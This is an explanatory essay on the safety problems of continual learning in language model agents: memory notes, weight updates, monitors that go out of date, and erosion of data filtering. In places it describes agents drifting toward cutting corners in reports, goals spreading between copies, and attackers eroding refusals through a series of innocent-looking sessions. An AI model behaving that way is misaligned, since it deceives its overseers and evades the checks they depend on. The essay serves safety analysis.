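# Making Continual Learning Safer in Language Model Agents: Where Developers, Evaluators and Regulators Can Act Early

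## What continual learning is and why it threatens existing safety measures

Continual learning is lasting change in a deployed AI system's behaviour that comes from the system's own experience in use, without a separate retraining project. An employee who makes a mistake one day can learn from it and work differently the next, but language models mostly do not learn this way. A company finishes training a model, tests it and sells access to the tested version, which does not change with use. Companies and university groups are now working to remove that limit, because an agent that improves at a job by doing it would be worth far more than one that does not. However, much of current safety practice assumes that deployed models do not learn from use.

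### How developers build and release a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token at a time. Most tokens are short words or parts of words. The output depends on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. During training, the model predicts the next token of some existing text, and a program compares the prediction with the real token and shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After enough repetitions, the weights hold grammar, facts, programming languages and habits of behavior, all mixed together in numbers that nobody can read like ordinary text.

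A model also works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents added by the surrounding software. Text in the window can change the output a great deal, but an ordinary model's weights keep only what it learned in training, and nothing from the window is added to them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

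An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files and search the web, then read the results and choose a next step. One example is a coding assistant that opens a company's code, changes a function and runs the tests.

Developers usually start by training a network on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data that includes examples of good answers, tasks with automatic scoring, and demonstrations of when to refuse. During training they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. They choose one checkpoint as the candidate for release and freeze its weights. Testers then put it through benchmarks (standard sets of questions) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour). If the company accepts the results, it releases that checkpoint, and every user's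 session runs on an identical copy.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues at Cambridge, Oxford and other institutions, explains the benefit of this order. In the standard picture, a released model responds to a given input the same way on any day and for any user, apart from some randomness in how models pick words. A test result from before release therefore still applies to the model people use. The model changes only when the developer or a customer deliberately changes it.

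### Four levels, from frozen to self-changing

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where the adaptation takes place. Their baseline is a frozen system, which carries nothing from one request to the next. In-context continual learning (CL1) builds up information during a single session and loses it when the session ends. Storage-based continual learning (CL2) adds an external store that the system writes to and reads again in later sessions. Parameter-based continual learning (CL3) changes the system itself after deployment, usually by changing its weights.

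A firm's test suite might wipe a shared database unless the person running it turns on a "safe" option, and a developer might explain this to the firm's coding assistant. If the assistant is a frozen system, the explanation helps only with that request, and the assistant issues the dangerous command again on the next one. If it learns in context, the correction lasts until the developer closes the session.

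If the same assistant has a memory store, it writes "always run the tests with the safe option" in a notes file. It reads the file whenever it starts, so it gets the command right for as long as that line exists. Anyone on the team can correct the line, and if they delete it, the assistant loses the lesson.

Now suppose that each night an automatic process collects the day's sessions, records which of the assistant's changes the developers accepted or rejected, and updates the model's weights to favor the kind they accepted. Some weeks later, the assistant uses the safe option even when its notes file is empty. But it has also learned whatever else was associated with acceptance. If busy developers tend to accept changes that come without a list of doubts, the assistant will list fewer doubts, and a reviewer won't be able to find and delete that behavior in a file.

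Pacchiardi and colleagues express all of this in one notation. They write $z_{s,t}$ for the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, which includes the conversation, the stored notes and the weights. The system draws its answer to an input $x$ from the probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. An update rule then produces the next state from the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value $z_{0,0}$, so the distribution depends only on $x$. In a learning system, two copies of the same release can answer the same question differently because their histories differ.

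The system partly shapes those histories itself. What the assistant writes affects what the developers later ask for, and an agent that chooses its own next step also partly chooses what it will learn from next. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this feedback loop makes it harder to predict how a system will end up.

Two plainer terms, text-based and weight-based learning, cover most cases. In text-based learning, the agent stores what it has learned as written notes, instructions or skills that it reads later, and its weights don't change. Most storage-based learning in current products works this way. Weight-based learning changes the weights and is the main case of CL3, although Pacchiardi and colleagues also count changes to how an agent's components fit together as CL3. Learning in context is continual learning only in a weak sense, because nothing learned is kept after the session ends,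 though a session can be long. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has a context window of a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A single assistant could also combine the levels by using a long context window, a notes file and nightly training.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude two kinds of change from their definition. One is fine-tuning that a user orders. For example, the imaginary firm might pay to have the model trained on its own code. The other is a new version from the developer. Both change the weights after an earlier release, but Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude them because neither involves continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. For safety, the more useful difference is that somebody decides to make these changes and can test the new checkpoint before anyone relies on it. The distinction can blur,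 though. A company that automatically retrained its model every night could call each morning's model a new version, but the label wouldn't make the model safer if the company didn't also test it.

### Four distinctions that set the level of risk

Systems at the same level can carry very different risks, depending on a few properties that their designers control.

What a model learns can be readable or opaque. When it keeps lessons in a notes file, people can read, edit and delete them. When it learns through a nightly weight update, an engineer can list every weight that changed and still not know what the model learned. Weight changes are usually harder to interpret than external memory, but there are exceptions. A system can store its external memory as arrays of numbers that people can't interpret, and researchers sometimes work out what a particular weight change does.

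Updates can be bounded or unbounded. A bounded update keeps the system within a set distance of its released checkpoint. Without such a limit, steps that each look harmless may add up to drift, a gradual change in what the system can do or tends to do, measured against the tested version. Drift is easier to undo with the notes file because the underlying model stays frozen, so removing the file restores the tested version.

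Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that an agent can learn separately for each user or centrally, through a single model that everyone uses, whether it stores lessons in memory or changes its weights. Much of the commercial value comes from sharing lessons, because one firm's discovery about a broken software library could save thousands of others from losing a day to the same problem. A mistaken or malicious lesson would spread the same way.

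Finally, a company can use a continual learner only internally or release it to the public. An AI company might keep an opaque, unbounded learner for its own researchers and sell tested snapshots of it. That would spare the public an unpredictable product, but the company would be using its least predictable system to work on its code and its next models, where outside testers and regulators see little.

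All four are matters of degree, and they compound. An opaque learner that serves one user and stays close to its checkpoint is a modest concern. If it instead learned without limit and shared everything with every copy, its developer would have very little to inspect and no easy way to undo what it had learned. Researchers disagree about whether text-based or weight-based learning will prevail.

### What exists in late 2026

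Storage-based learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, is already common in products. Pacchiardi and colleagues give as examples the memory in chatbots such as ChatGPT, the folders of "skills" that agents can load, and retrieval systems that fetch stored documents into the context window. Coding agents also commonly read a notes file at the start of each session and add to it as they work.

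Models that learn by updating their weights are much further from the market. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post of 27 October 2026, described deployed language models as "largely static". The flagship models released in November fit that description. For example, TecAdmin gives Claude Fable 5.2 a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, the date its training data ends. News coverage from October and November 2026 reported no general-purpose model whose weights learn from ordinary use. This doesn't prove that none exists, since companies say little about what they run internally.

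The closest product on sale, from the start-up Trajectory, is narrower. Trajectory had 18 people and had just raised $45 million at a $300 million valuation when the business magazine Inc. Russia reported on it in November 2026. A customer takes a model with freely downloadable weights, connects Trajectory's platform to its working applications, and collects data on how well the model performs. The platform then uses that data to retrain the model automatically. Customers including Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models the fine points of contract analysis and company valuation. The founders stress that a human keeps control of the training, which they call the critical difference between their product and unsupervised self-improvement.

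Whether Trajectory's product is continual learning in the strict sense depends on what that human does. It is if a lawyer's corrections update the model's weights without anyone ordering the training run, but if an engineer launches each run and tests the result, it is frequent fine-tuning. In both cases the model learns one trade for one customer, which is very different from a general public assistant that changes with everything its users do.

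Two other stories from the same month could make it seem that the barrier between use and training has already gone. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes how Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and his collaborators had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, edit the weights of models thousands of times smaller. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 0.016% of one small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In the second story, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, along with graded practice answers and a workspace for testing edits. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

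These results are striking, though the second has not been peer reviewed. Both came from deliberate edits in experiments, and neither system learned from work it was doing for anyone. The Illinois model also returned to its original weights before each session, so its gains did not accumulate.

### Research on models that train themselves

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, MIT, June 2025) presented SEAL, the best-known demonstration of weight-based learning for language models. SEAL trains a model to write its own study notes and then learn from them. The paper compares this to how students study, since they seldom learn from a textbook as it stands and rewrite it as notes first.

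Zweiger and colleagues' method uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of the passage's implications. A training program fine-tunes the model on that list, using a low-compute method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several for each passage, the program tries each one, and it trains the model to write more like the one that most improved its score on the questions. The researchers first tried more elaborate reinforcement learning methods and found them unstable.

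On SQuAD, a standard collection of passages with questions, the model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after fine-tuning on the raw passages. Fine-tuning on self-edits from the trained model raised that to 47.0%, a better result than with notes by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The second experiment used visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of grids. In each self-edit, the model chose from preset options: which rotations and flips to apply to the examples for extra practice, how fast to learn, and how many times to go over the data. The researchers trained a small model, with about a billion weights, on 11 puzzles and tested it on 8 others, with five self-edits for each. Of those 40 attempts, 72.5% led to the right answer, compared with 20% when the model had no prior training in writing self-edits and 0% when it had only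 the examples in its context window. The results show that a model can learn to choose how to train. They do not measure its general ability at such puzzles, because the researchers picked ones it could solve with the best human-designed settings, which still outperformed SEAL.

In SEAL, the model has less control over its own changes than the phrase "self-adapting" suggests. It controls only the training data and a few settings, and a fixed procedure turns these into new weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, has the same limits, but it defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system intends to modify itself to do better at a task. In principle, that could be arbitrary code, including code that rewrites the software around the model.

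SEAL's outer loop also needs questions with known answers to distinguish good self-edits from bad ones, and a workplace seldom supplies them. A product would have to use a substitute, such as whether a customer accepted the work. The reward measures only performance on the task at hand, so it would not reflect whether the same update had made the model ruder or less careful elsewhere.

Google's research addresses a different obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as training adds new ones. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) proposed treating a model as a set of smaller learning problems, one inside another. The sleep method of Behrouz and colleagues builds on this with a model whose parts update at different rates. While "awake", the model takes in new material through its fast-changing parts. During "sleep", it receives little or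 no input and unlocks fresh weights in its slower parts. The model's earlier version acts as teacher to the enlarged one, so that recent knowledge is stored in the new weights and the old ones stay unchanged. In a second stage, "dreaming", the model generates its own practice material and trains on it without human supervision.

Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* summarises Google's reported results. The model learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another and lost almost nothing of the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting. It also learned facts from documents better than an earlier self-editing method. The article describes the work as research that Google has not put into a product, and notes that the model learns within a fixed architecture and under training rules set by people. The dreaming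 can still be unsupervised, because people can set those rules without anyone checking the practice material. A separate paper also titled *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, describes a model that turns recent context into lasting weights before clearing the context, and tests it on tasks that include synthetic ones.

In the Google paper, Behrouz and colleagues write that a continual learner has no clear border between training time and test time. This matters more for safety than any of the paper's scores, because the usual order of training, freezing, testing and releasing a model depends on that border.

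### The last-mover argument

Safety measures have a last-mover advantage when developers apply them after all learning has ended. The argument that continual learning removes this advantage has five steps.

1. Developers shape and check a model's conduct in the last stages before release. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, give it character training (training meant to give a model a stable set of values and manners), red-team it, and set up monitors that watch its output.
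2. After release the weights stay the same, so no later training can undo that conduct or make those checks out of date.
3. Continual learning, when it works in the weights, is later training. When it works through stored notes, it has some of the same effect, because the notes steer the model each time it reads them.
4. The material for this learning comes from deployment, and nobody has selected it with safety in mind.
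5. So safety measures no longer have the final influence on the system's conduct, and evidence from before release no longer settles how the system will behave.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. A developer who finds that a training exercise rewards cheating can remove it, but an agent at work meets whatever incentives the job has. A call-centre worker whose bonus depends on short calls learns, without being taught, to get rid of callers with difficult problems. An agent that learns from the same measure of success could pick up the same habit and carry it into work where the measure does not apply.

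The second step overstates how secure models are without continual learning. Users can already talk models out of their refusals within a single long session, which Pacchiardi and colleagues count as an existing failure of in-context learning. Customers fine-tune models, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. But the effects of a long session end with the session, and someone has to decide to fine-tune a model. Continual learning would make such changes lasting and routine, even when users don't intend to change anything.

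Developers can probably make safety training the last step again by repeating a little of it after each round of learning, and for refusals or manners this may take little effort. Checking the result is harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a fresh test after every step of adaptation would be ideal, but judge it infeasible for systems that change often and separately for each user. Continual learning also has a safety benefit, since a developer who can train a deployed agent can correct it within a day of seeing it go wrong, but this helps only with faults that somebody has noticed.

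The argument shows only that developers lose a guarantee they used to get automatically. It does not show that agents will get worse as they learn; whether learning in use erodes safety training is a question for experiments. The loss also affects the safeguards around the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that engineers calibrate monitors on the released checkpoint, so a monitor may raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, or miss a kind of failure that did not exist at release. In general, methods for restricting an untrusted model are harder to design when its abilities and knowledge can change after the developer has measured them.

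A change in the agent's goals would be the most serious kind of drift, and it could happen in three ways. First, training on one narrow kind of work could have unplanned effects on the agent's behaviour elsewhere. For example, an assistant that earns approval for passing tests might become more willing to cut corners in its reports. Second, an agent with conflicting instructions could settle on a simpler principle by reasoning about them, store that conclusion, and act on it from then on. Third, a goal that arises in one copy of the agent could spread to the others through shared notes or shared weights.

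### Dangerous knowledge that comes back after release

Safety measures that act at the very start of training are lost in a different way. The clearest example is filtering the training data. A developer who does not want a model to help with biological weapons can train it to refuse, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a clever prompt or further training may bring it out. The developer can instead remove the relevant documents before training begins, so that the model learns little about the subject.

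In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats, then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text, outperforming existing safeguards added after the main training by more than a factor of ten. They found no damage to unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the context window, for instance through a search tool.

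In a frozen model that weakness lasts for one session. An agent with a memory store can keep what it found, organise it and return to it the next day, and an agent whose weights update can learn from it. Continual learning also makes an attack harder to spot. A company that offers fine-tuning can scan a customer's whole dataset before training, but a continual learner learns from one conversation at a time, and each may look innocent. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends a series of seemingly harmless chemistry tutoring requests that together shift the model's readiness to refuse.

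The filter would perhaps keep much of its value for a private learner that changes its weights slowly. At 10,000 tokens per session, 300 million tokens would take 30,000 sessions, which no single user would reach by chatting. But a learner that shares lessons among many users could gather relevant text much faster. The 300 million figure is also for ordinary fine-tuning, while methods like SEAL are designed to learn more from each passage. An attacker who can fill a notes file may not need to change the weights at all.

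A developer can filter the notes file directly, since it holds far less text than everything the agent has read, and delete whatever should not be there. With weight-based learning, the filter has to work earlier, by blocking updates from any exchange that looks suspect, and it has to judge each exchange on its own. Either way, the developer has to keep filtering for as long as the agent is in use, instead of only once before training. That includes filtering out material the developer might withhold for other reasons, such as descriptions of how its monitors work, which an agent could find in the company's own documents and remember.

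## What makes an intervention workable before the capability exists

Efforts to make continual learning safer have to plan for systems that mostly do not exist yet. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a paper from the AI safety group Aether, acknowledges that current models learn so weakly in use that it is hard to find good places to intervene. A company could spend a year building checks for nightly weight updates and then find that agents do all their learning through notes, or it could build an excellent tool for auditing notes shortly before developers stop using them.

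David Collingridge described the general problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The social control of technology* (1980). Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only after people have built it into products, deployed it widely and come to depend on it. That dependence also makes it hard to control.

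Continual learning fits the Collingridge dilemma imperfectly. People know more about it than they usually know about a technology this young, because agents already use notes files and engineers have fine-tuned models for years. *The Collingridge Dilemma* (Morozov, 2012) summarises Collingridge as holding that regulation can succeed while a technology is young. Continual learning is harder to control than this suggests, because a handful of competing companies decide how the leading agents learn and do much of the work where outsiders can't see it. Steering it early is probably still easier than steering it late.

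Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions they can reverse, correct and adjust, so that they can still control a technology after it matures. He did not conclude that they should get better at prediction. For continual learning, this means people can start work without guessing which algorithm will prevail, but they have to find choices that would let them correct whichever one does.

The case for acting early then rests on four premises:

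1. People can name the properties that set the risk without knowing the algorithm.
2. Today's memory systems and repeated fine-tuning are usable test beds.
3. Early design choices persist, because tools and habits form around them.
4. The safety gain outweighs any speeding up of the capability.

Not every intervention needs all four. A campaign to steer the industry towards readable notes does, since it would be pointless if the notes soon disappeared and harmful if it mainly helped companies build stronger learners sooner. Keeping an untouched copy of the released checkpoint needs much less, because it costs little, doesn't speed up development, and is useful whatever practices the industry adopts later.

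### Naming the risk without knowing the algorithm

A rule that a car must stop within a certain distance applies to petrol and electric cars alike, because it concerns only what the car does. The risk of a continual learner similarly depends on properties that people can ask about without knowing how it learns: whether they can read what it has learned, how much its updates can change it, and how widely its lessons spread. The Aether researchers classify learners by these properties without tying any property to one learning method.

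The last-mover argument doesn't depend on the algorithm either. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a conference on lifelong learning agents, gives a similar warning about changing models in general.

Terms such as "bounded" don't specify what to measure. An engineer could limit how many of a model's weights an update may change, but a 1% limit would have allowed the tiny edit that GPT-6 Astra used to transform a small model's maths score. An engineer could instead limit how much the model's answers change, which is closer to what people care about, but this detects changes only on the questions that somebody thought to ask.

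The word "readable" has the same problem. Suppose an agent writes in its notes, "handle the Hamburg account as before". Any reviewer can read the sentence, but it gives almost no idea of what the agent will do next.

The list of properties might also leave something out. The Aether researchers name five parts of an agent that can take lasting updates: the weights, the context window, memory banks (which may hold text or arrays of numbers), the software around the model, and the tools it uses. They add that a future architecture could introduce another part that proves central. A safeguard designed for the five known parts might not cover it.

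One approach is to define each property by what people can do, because such a definition can apply even to a component that nobody has invented yet. The properties could be that a reviewer can find out what changed since yesterday, that an engineer can stop a change before it takes effect or restore the earlier state, and that the company can keep what an agent learns from one customer from reaching others.

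However, nobody can write the actual test for such a component in advance, so the first premise holds only for the direction of an intervention, not for exact thresholds. A regulator who now banned updates to more than 1% of a model's weights would probably have chosen the wrong number and the wrong thing to measure. A requirement that developers show they can restore the tested version would still make sense after several changes of method.

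### Using today's systems as test beds

The Aether researchers count the notes and skills files of coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md, as early forms of continual learning. A researcher can run an agent through several hundred sessions, let it write its own files, and then give the same tasks to a fresh copy without the files. Any difference in behavior between the two copies comes from the files or from randomness in the model's answers, and the researcher can delete lines from the files one at a time to find the cause.

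For weight-based learning, the nearest substitute is repeated fine-tuning. The researcher takes a model with public weights, trains it on a month of simulated office work, tests it, and repeats the process with each following month's work. This setup preserves the long series of updates after safety training, although a real continual learner would also decide for itself when and from what to learn. By asking the same safety questions after each round, the researcher can see whether refusals weaken gradually or collapse at one step. Training a second copy on the same jobs, but giving approval only for honest reports, would show whether the reward or the amount of training caused any decline in safety. Neither experiment needs the resources of a large AI company if the model is small.

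Still, experiments on today's weak learners can understate or overstate the danger. An agent that makes poor use of its notes might ignore a harmful one, so an experiment would miss a danger to agents that use notes better. Crude fine-tuning, meanwhile, can make continual learning look worse than it will be. For example, catastrophic forgetting might make a model lose its refusals along with other abilities, such as speaking French, but that danger might disappear if a later method solved forgetting. The Aether researchers also expect that once deployed agents carry the equivalent of months of experience in memory, evaluators may be unable to recreate realistic conditions before release.

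The experiments are still useful despite these objections, but one result on one small model is weak evidence about future agents. An effect is much more likely to carry over to those agents if it grows with stronger models, better update methods and longer histories. If it shrinks as models forget less, it was probably caused by a flaw in the update method.

A harder objection is that future learning may be fundamentally different from anything a notes file or a little fine-tuning can imitate. Whether it will be depends on which form of continual learning prevails, which has long been disputed.

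### Will agents learn through notes or through weights?

Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that notes and long context windows cannot replace changes to the weights. He distinguishes information from knowledge. Notes can help an agent keep track of what is going on, but real continual learning, as he uses the term, gives the learner new ways of thinking that build on one another, including ideas nobody has shown it. People learn this way, and so did AlphaZero, which became an expert at board games by playing against itself. He argues that no system of scratchpads could substitute for the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert.

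In the discussion under the post, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't already answer, or develop the subject further.

His reason is that the network sends the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, but the ideas in the textbook depend on each other. To understand eigenvectors, a reader first has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. A model with none of this in its weights would have to work through the whole sequence within those few layers. It could write notes to itself, but it would read them with the same weights, so they would make as little sense to it as the textbook did. A human student changes as she studies, so after a few weeks she begins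 to understand sentences that were nonsense to her at first.

One commenter replied that writing gets around the limit on layers, because the results of the model's last layers come out as words that go back into its first layers at the next step. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could teach it to write explanations it can absorb quickly and to try a different explanation when one fails. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research requires anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because models have already learned statistics, machine learning and the other subjects involved.

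Another reader worried that ten years earlier the same reasoning would have ruled out models doing eight-hour programming jobs. Byrnes answered that a system that has read so much code can do those jobs without learning anything new, just as a person who had read code day and night for a hundred years could do them by combining familiar ideas.

Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained offer a partial comparison, since they could use information about biological threats when it appeared in the context window. But they had presumably still learned the ordinary biology needed to make sense of it, so they don't settle the question. Byrnes also cautions against concluding that language models can't reach superintelligence, and he expects somebody to invent a true continual learning algorithm eventually. That would be awkward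 for safety, because agents that take notes could dominate for years and then quickly lose to a new algorithm whose inventors had no particular reason to make it readable.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expects learning to go back into the weights, but he argues from the data that jobs provide. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he writes that AI companies are betting on training models on millions of tasks that a program can score. This works well when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical sandboxes. Nobody can replay an election, a court case or the founding of a company that way, and the useful information comes only from doing the real thing, often after months. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing to run models for users, and he calls it a waste that this work teaches the models almost nothing.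 He thinks that an ever-growing context can't hold everything a model could learn from this work, and that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalise.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares note-taking agents to a line of students learning the saxophone. The first student tries, fails and writes down what went wrong. The next reads the notes and tries, but has never played the instrument either.

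The comparison probably favours Patel's side too much, because playing an instrument is a physical skill that words capture badly, while much office work already takes place in documents. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's response to an earlier round of the same argument. It accepts that memory and small add-on weight updates won't produce radical change, but argues that they could teach a model a user's preferences, and that a developer could occasionally fine-tune the whole system. Patel himself gives the strongest version of the opposing view. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, but if a context window could hold those six months, the weights might not need to change.

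The case for notes doesn't depend on any theoretical breakthrough. An agent would keep short memories that are always in its context, such as "this company prefers German", and longer documentation on disk that it opens when needed. Suppose it has a context window of a million tokens and reserves half for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which could take over the notes and shorten them. The agent would get local knowledge from its notes and general ability from each new release.

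On this view, notes work badly today mainly because models are poor at judging what a fresh copy will need to know. Developers could train that skill directly by having one copy do a job and write notes, having a second use them on related and unrelated tasks, and rewarding the combined result, minus a penalty for long notes. That penalty should worry anyone who favours notes for safety reasons, because it rewards shorthand, which under enough pressure could become text that people can't follow.

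Herbie Bradley ran an informal Twitter poll about the first AI system able to act as a drop-in knowledge worker, meaning one that could take over an office job much as a new employee would. Most respondents expected it to learn through notes, in the form of a collection of text files and a way of retrieving them. This is weak evidence, because the respondents were self-selected and were only reporting what they expected to happen. The poll also asked only about the first such system, and another kind might overtake it a year later. And since a drop-in office worker doesn't have to invent new sciences, someone could agree with everything Byrnes says and still vote for text files.

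People disagree as much about timing. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research may have brought weight-based learning closer than people assume. The two forms may also become harder to tell apart. A reader of Byrnes's post points to Doc-to-LoRA, a method the company Sakana published in February 2026. One network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of extra weights for another. An agent could use a similar method to turn yesterday's notes into weights overnight.

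The forecasts conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. Bradley asked what the first AI office worker would use, Byrnes is concerned with open-ended discovery over decades, and Patel with skills that can be learned only on the job. Notes will probably dominate products for the next few years, since they already work and leave the model frozen. Weight updates will probably take over at least some of the learning later. The Aether researchers see a strong case that parts of effective continual learning need weight updates, because models handle large amounts of interrelated new material badly in context, but they are unsure which mechanism will dominate.

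Researchers therefore need both test beds. Notes files let them study agents that people already use, and repeated fine-tuning lets them spot problems early in a form of learning that may arrive with little notice. They can learn little from either about the open-ended learner that Byrnes has in mind, so plans for that system have to rely more on general abilities such as rollback (returning a system to an earlier saved state).

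### Do early designs last?

A technology shows path dependence when an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt, so the outcome depends on history as well as merit. Suppose agents that learn through notes are the first to handle projects lasting several months. Companies would then build search tools, backups and access rules for text. Teams would find ways for several agents to share a file, and engineers would get used to finding faults by reading an agent's notes. A rival that learns by updating its weights would have to perform well enough to justify replacing all of this, as well as the extra hours engineers would spend on faults they could no longer find by reading.

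Researchers make the same argument about chains of thought, the text that many models write while working towards an answer. A model could instead reason in long lists of numbers, sometimes called neuralese, which can carry more information per step than a word can. But developers read chains of thought to find out why a model failed and to catch it misbehaving. Because they rely on this text, an unreadable method would have to offer a larger improvement to replace it than it otherwise would.

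It is less clear how much the comparison proves. Readable reasoning could persist because companies value it, which would be path dependence, or because the alternative doesn't yet work well enough, which would not. The evidence would be stronger if companies turned down reasoning in numbers even though it had a modest, proven advantage. Until that happens, chains of thought show only that the argument is plausible.

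Competition is the main threat to the premise. The Aether researchers acknowledge that agents limited to text-based updates might be outcompeted. Replacement costs can hold back a rival that is 5% better, but would do little to hold back one that does the job in half the time. The gain Patel describes, from a model that learns from everything its users do, would be substantial. A single company could create this competitive pressure by releasing such a system, and so could a group that openly publishes the system's weights.

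Switching may also be easier than it looks. Coding agents are good at rewriting software to fit a new format, so tools built around text may not prevent a switch for long. A large archive of clear notes would help the move to weights, because it is good training data. A company that had spent two years collecting its agents' lessons in plain English could fine-tune a model on them and delete the archive. Customers' habits also have little effect on the systems that an AI company runs only for its own researchers, because those systems have no outside buyers who want to inspect the memory.

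Path dependence can protect bad designs too. If the first popular memory system stored lessons as numbers that people can't read, the same tools and habits would grow around it, and the burden of replacing it would fall on safety researchers. This is a reason to act early, though it also makes early mistakes harder to correct.

The third premise is therefore true in a limited form. Early choices probably matter for a few years or product generations, and they matter less inside AI companies than outside them. That time could still be valuable if researchers used it to prepare safeguards for weight-based learning. But it would be a mistake to promote notes on the assumption that doing so will permanently prevent a shift to weight-based learning.

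### When faster progress cancels the safety gain

Differential development means speeding up safer forms of a technology relative to more dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks, calling it differential technological development. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from other technologies. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, they may be able to change the order, which matters because a protection such as a vaccine does more good if it exists before the disease spreads.

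The safer and more dangerous forms of continual learning are versions of the same capability, so work on one can easily advance the other. The Aether researchers favour three kinds of project: clarifying which approaches are likely and what they would mean for safety, building safer designs, and creating evaluations. All three could also help developers who only want a stronger learner. They can use a clear analysis of which approach will work to decide where to invest. A better notes system improves their product, and an evaluation of how well agents learn gives them a score to raise.

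Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it is to weigh a method's safety benefits against its role in speeding up AI development. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that score well. This made language models more helpful and easier to steer, and it gave developers a practical way to teach refusals. It also made chatbots good enough for the general public, and their success brought in money and competitors that likely sped up the field. Someone who thinks companies would have found another way to make models useful within a year will put little blame on the method for that acceleration. But by the same reasoning, the method deserves little credit for safety if the alternative would have made models just as easy to steer.

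OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, raises the same difficulty. OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering, in ordinary language that the company could monitor. This helped make readable reasoning standard when developers might have chosen something worse, but it also showed competitors a new way to improve their models. Whether o1 was good for safety depends on what developers would have done without it. It may have prevented a serious loss of oversight if they would otherwise have built models that reason in unreadable numbers. If every company was about to adopt text anyway, o1 mostly made models improve sooner.

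A simple calculation helps to show what such judgements depend on. All the figures here are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers will settle on a readable design for continual learning. The risk of a catastrophe is 4% if they do and 10% if they don't, which gives an overall risk of 7%. A research project raises the chance of a readable design to 55%. The overall risk is now

$$0.55 \times 4\% + 0.45 \times 10\% = 6.7\%,$$

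so the project has removed 0.3 percentage points. But it also brings continual learning forward, leaving everyone less time to prepare. If each lost month adds 0.1 points of risk, the project breaks even at three months of acceleration. At one month it is clearly worthwhile, and at six months it does more harm than good.

In general, if a project raises the chance of the safer design by $\Delta p$, the two designs carry risks $r_{\text{safe}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$, and each lost month adds $c$, the break-even point in months is

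$$m^* = \frac{\Delta p \,(r_{\text{other}} - r_{\text{safe}})}{c}.$$

The result depends heavily on all three quantities. If the readable design carried a risk of 8% instead of 4%, the project would remove only 0.1 percentage points of risk and break even at one month. The result also depends on whether the project could backfire. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it raises the probability of a readable design by five points and a 40% chance that it lowers it by five, perhaps because other developers copy its method of organising memories but store them as numbers. The average gain is then only one point, and the break-even point falls to about 18 days.

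The formula includes only the months lost because of the project. If a competitor would have published the same idea eight weeks later, the project accounts for at most about eight lost weeks, however impressive the idea is. A lost month does more harm if people would have used it to prepare than if nobody was working on the problem.

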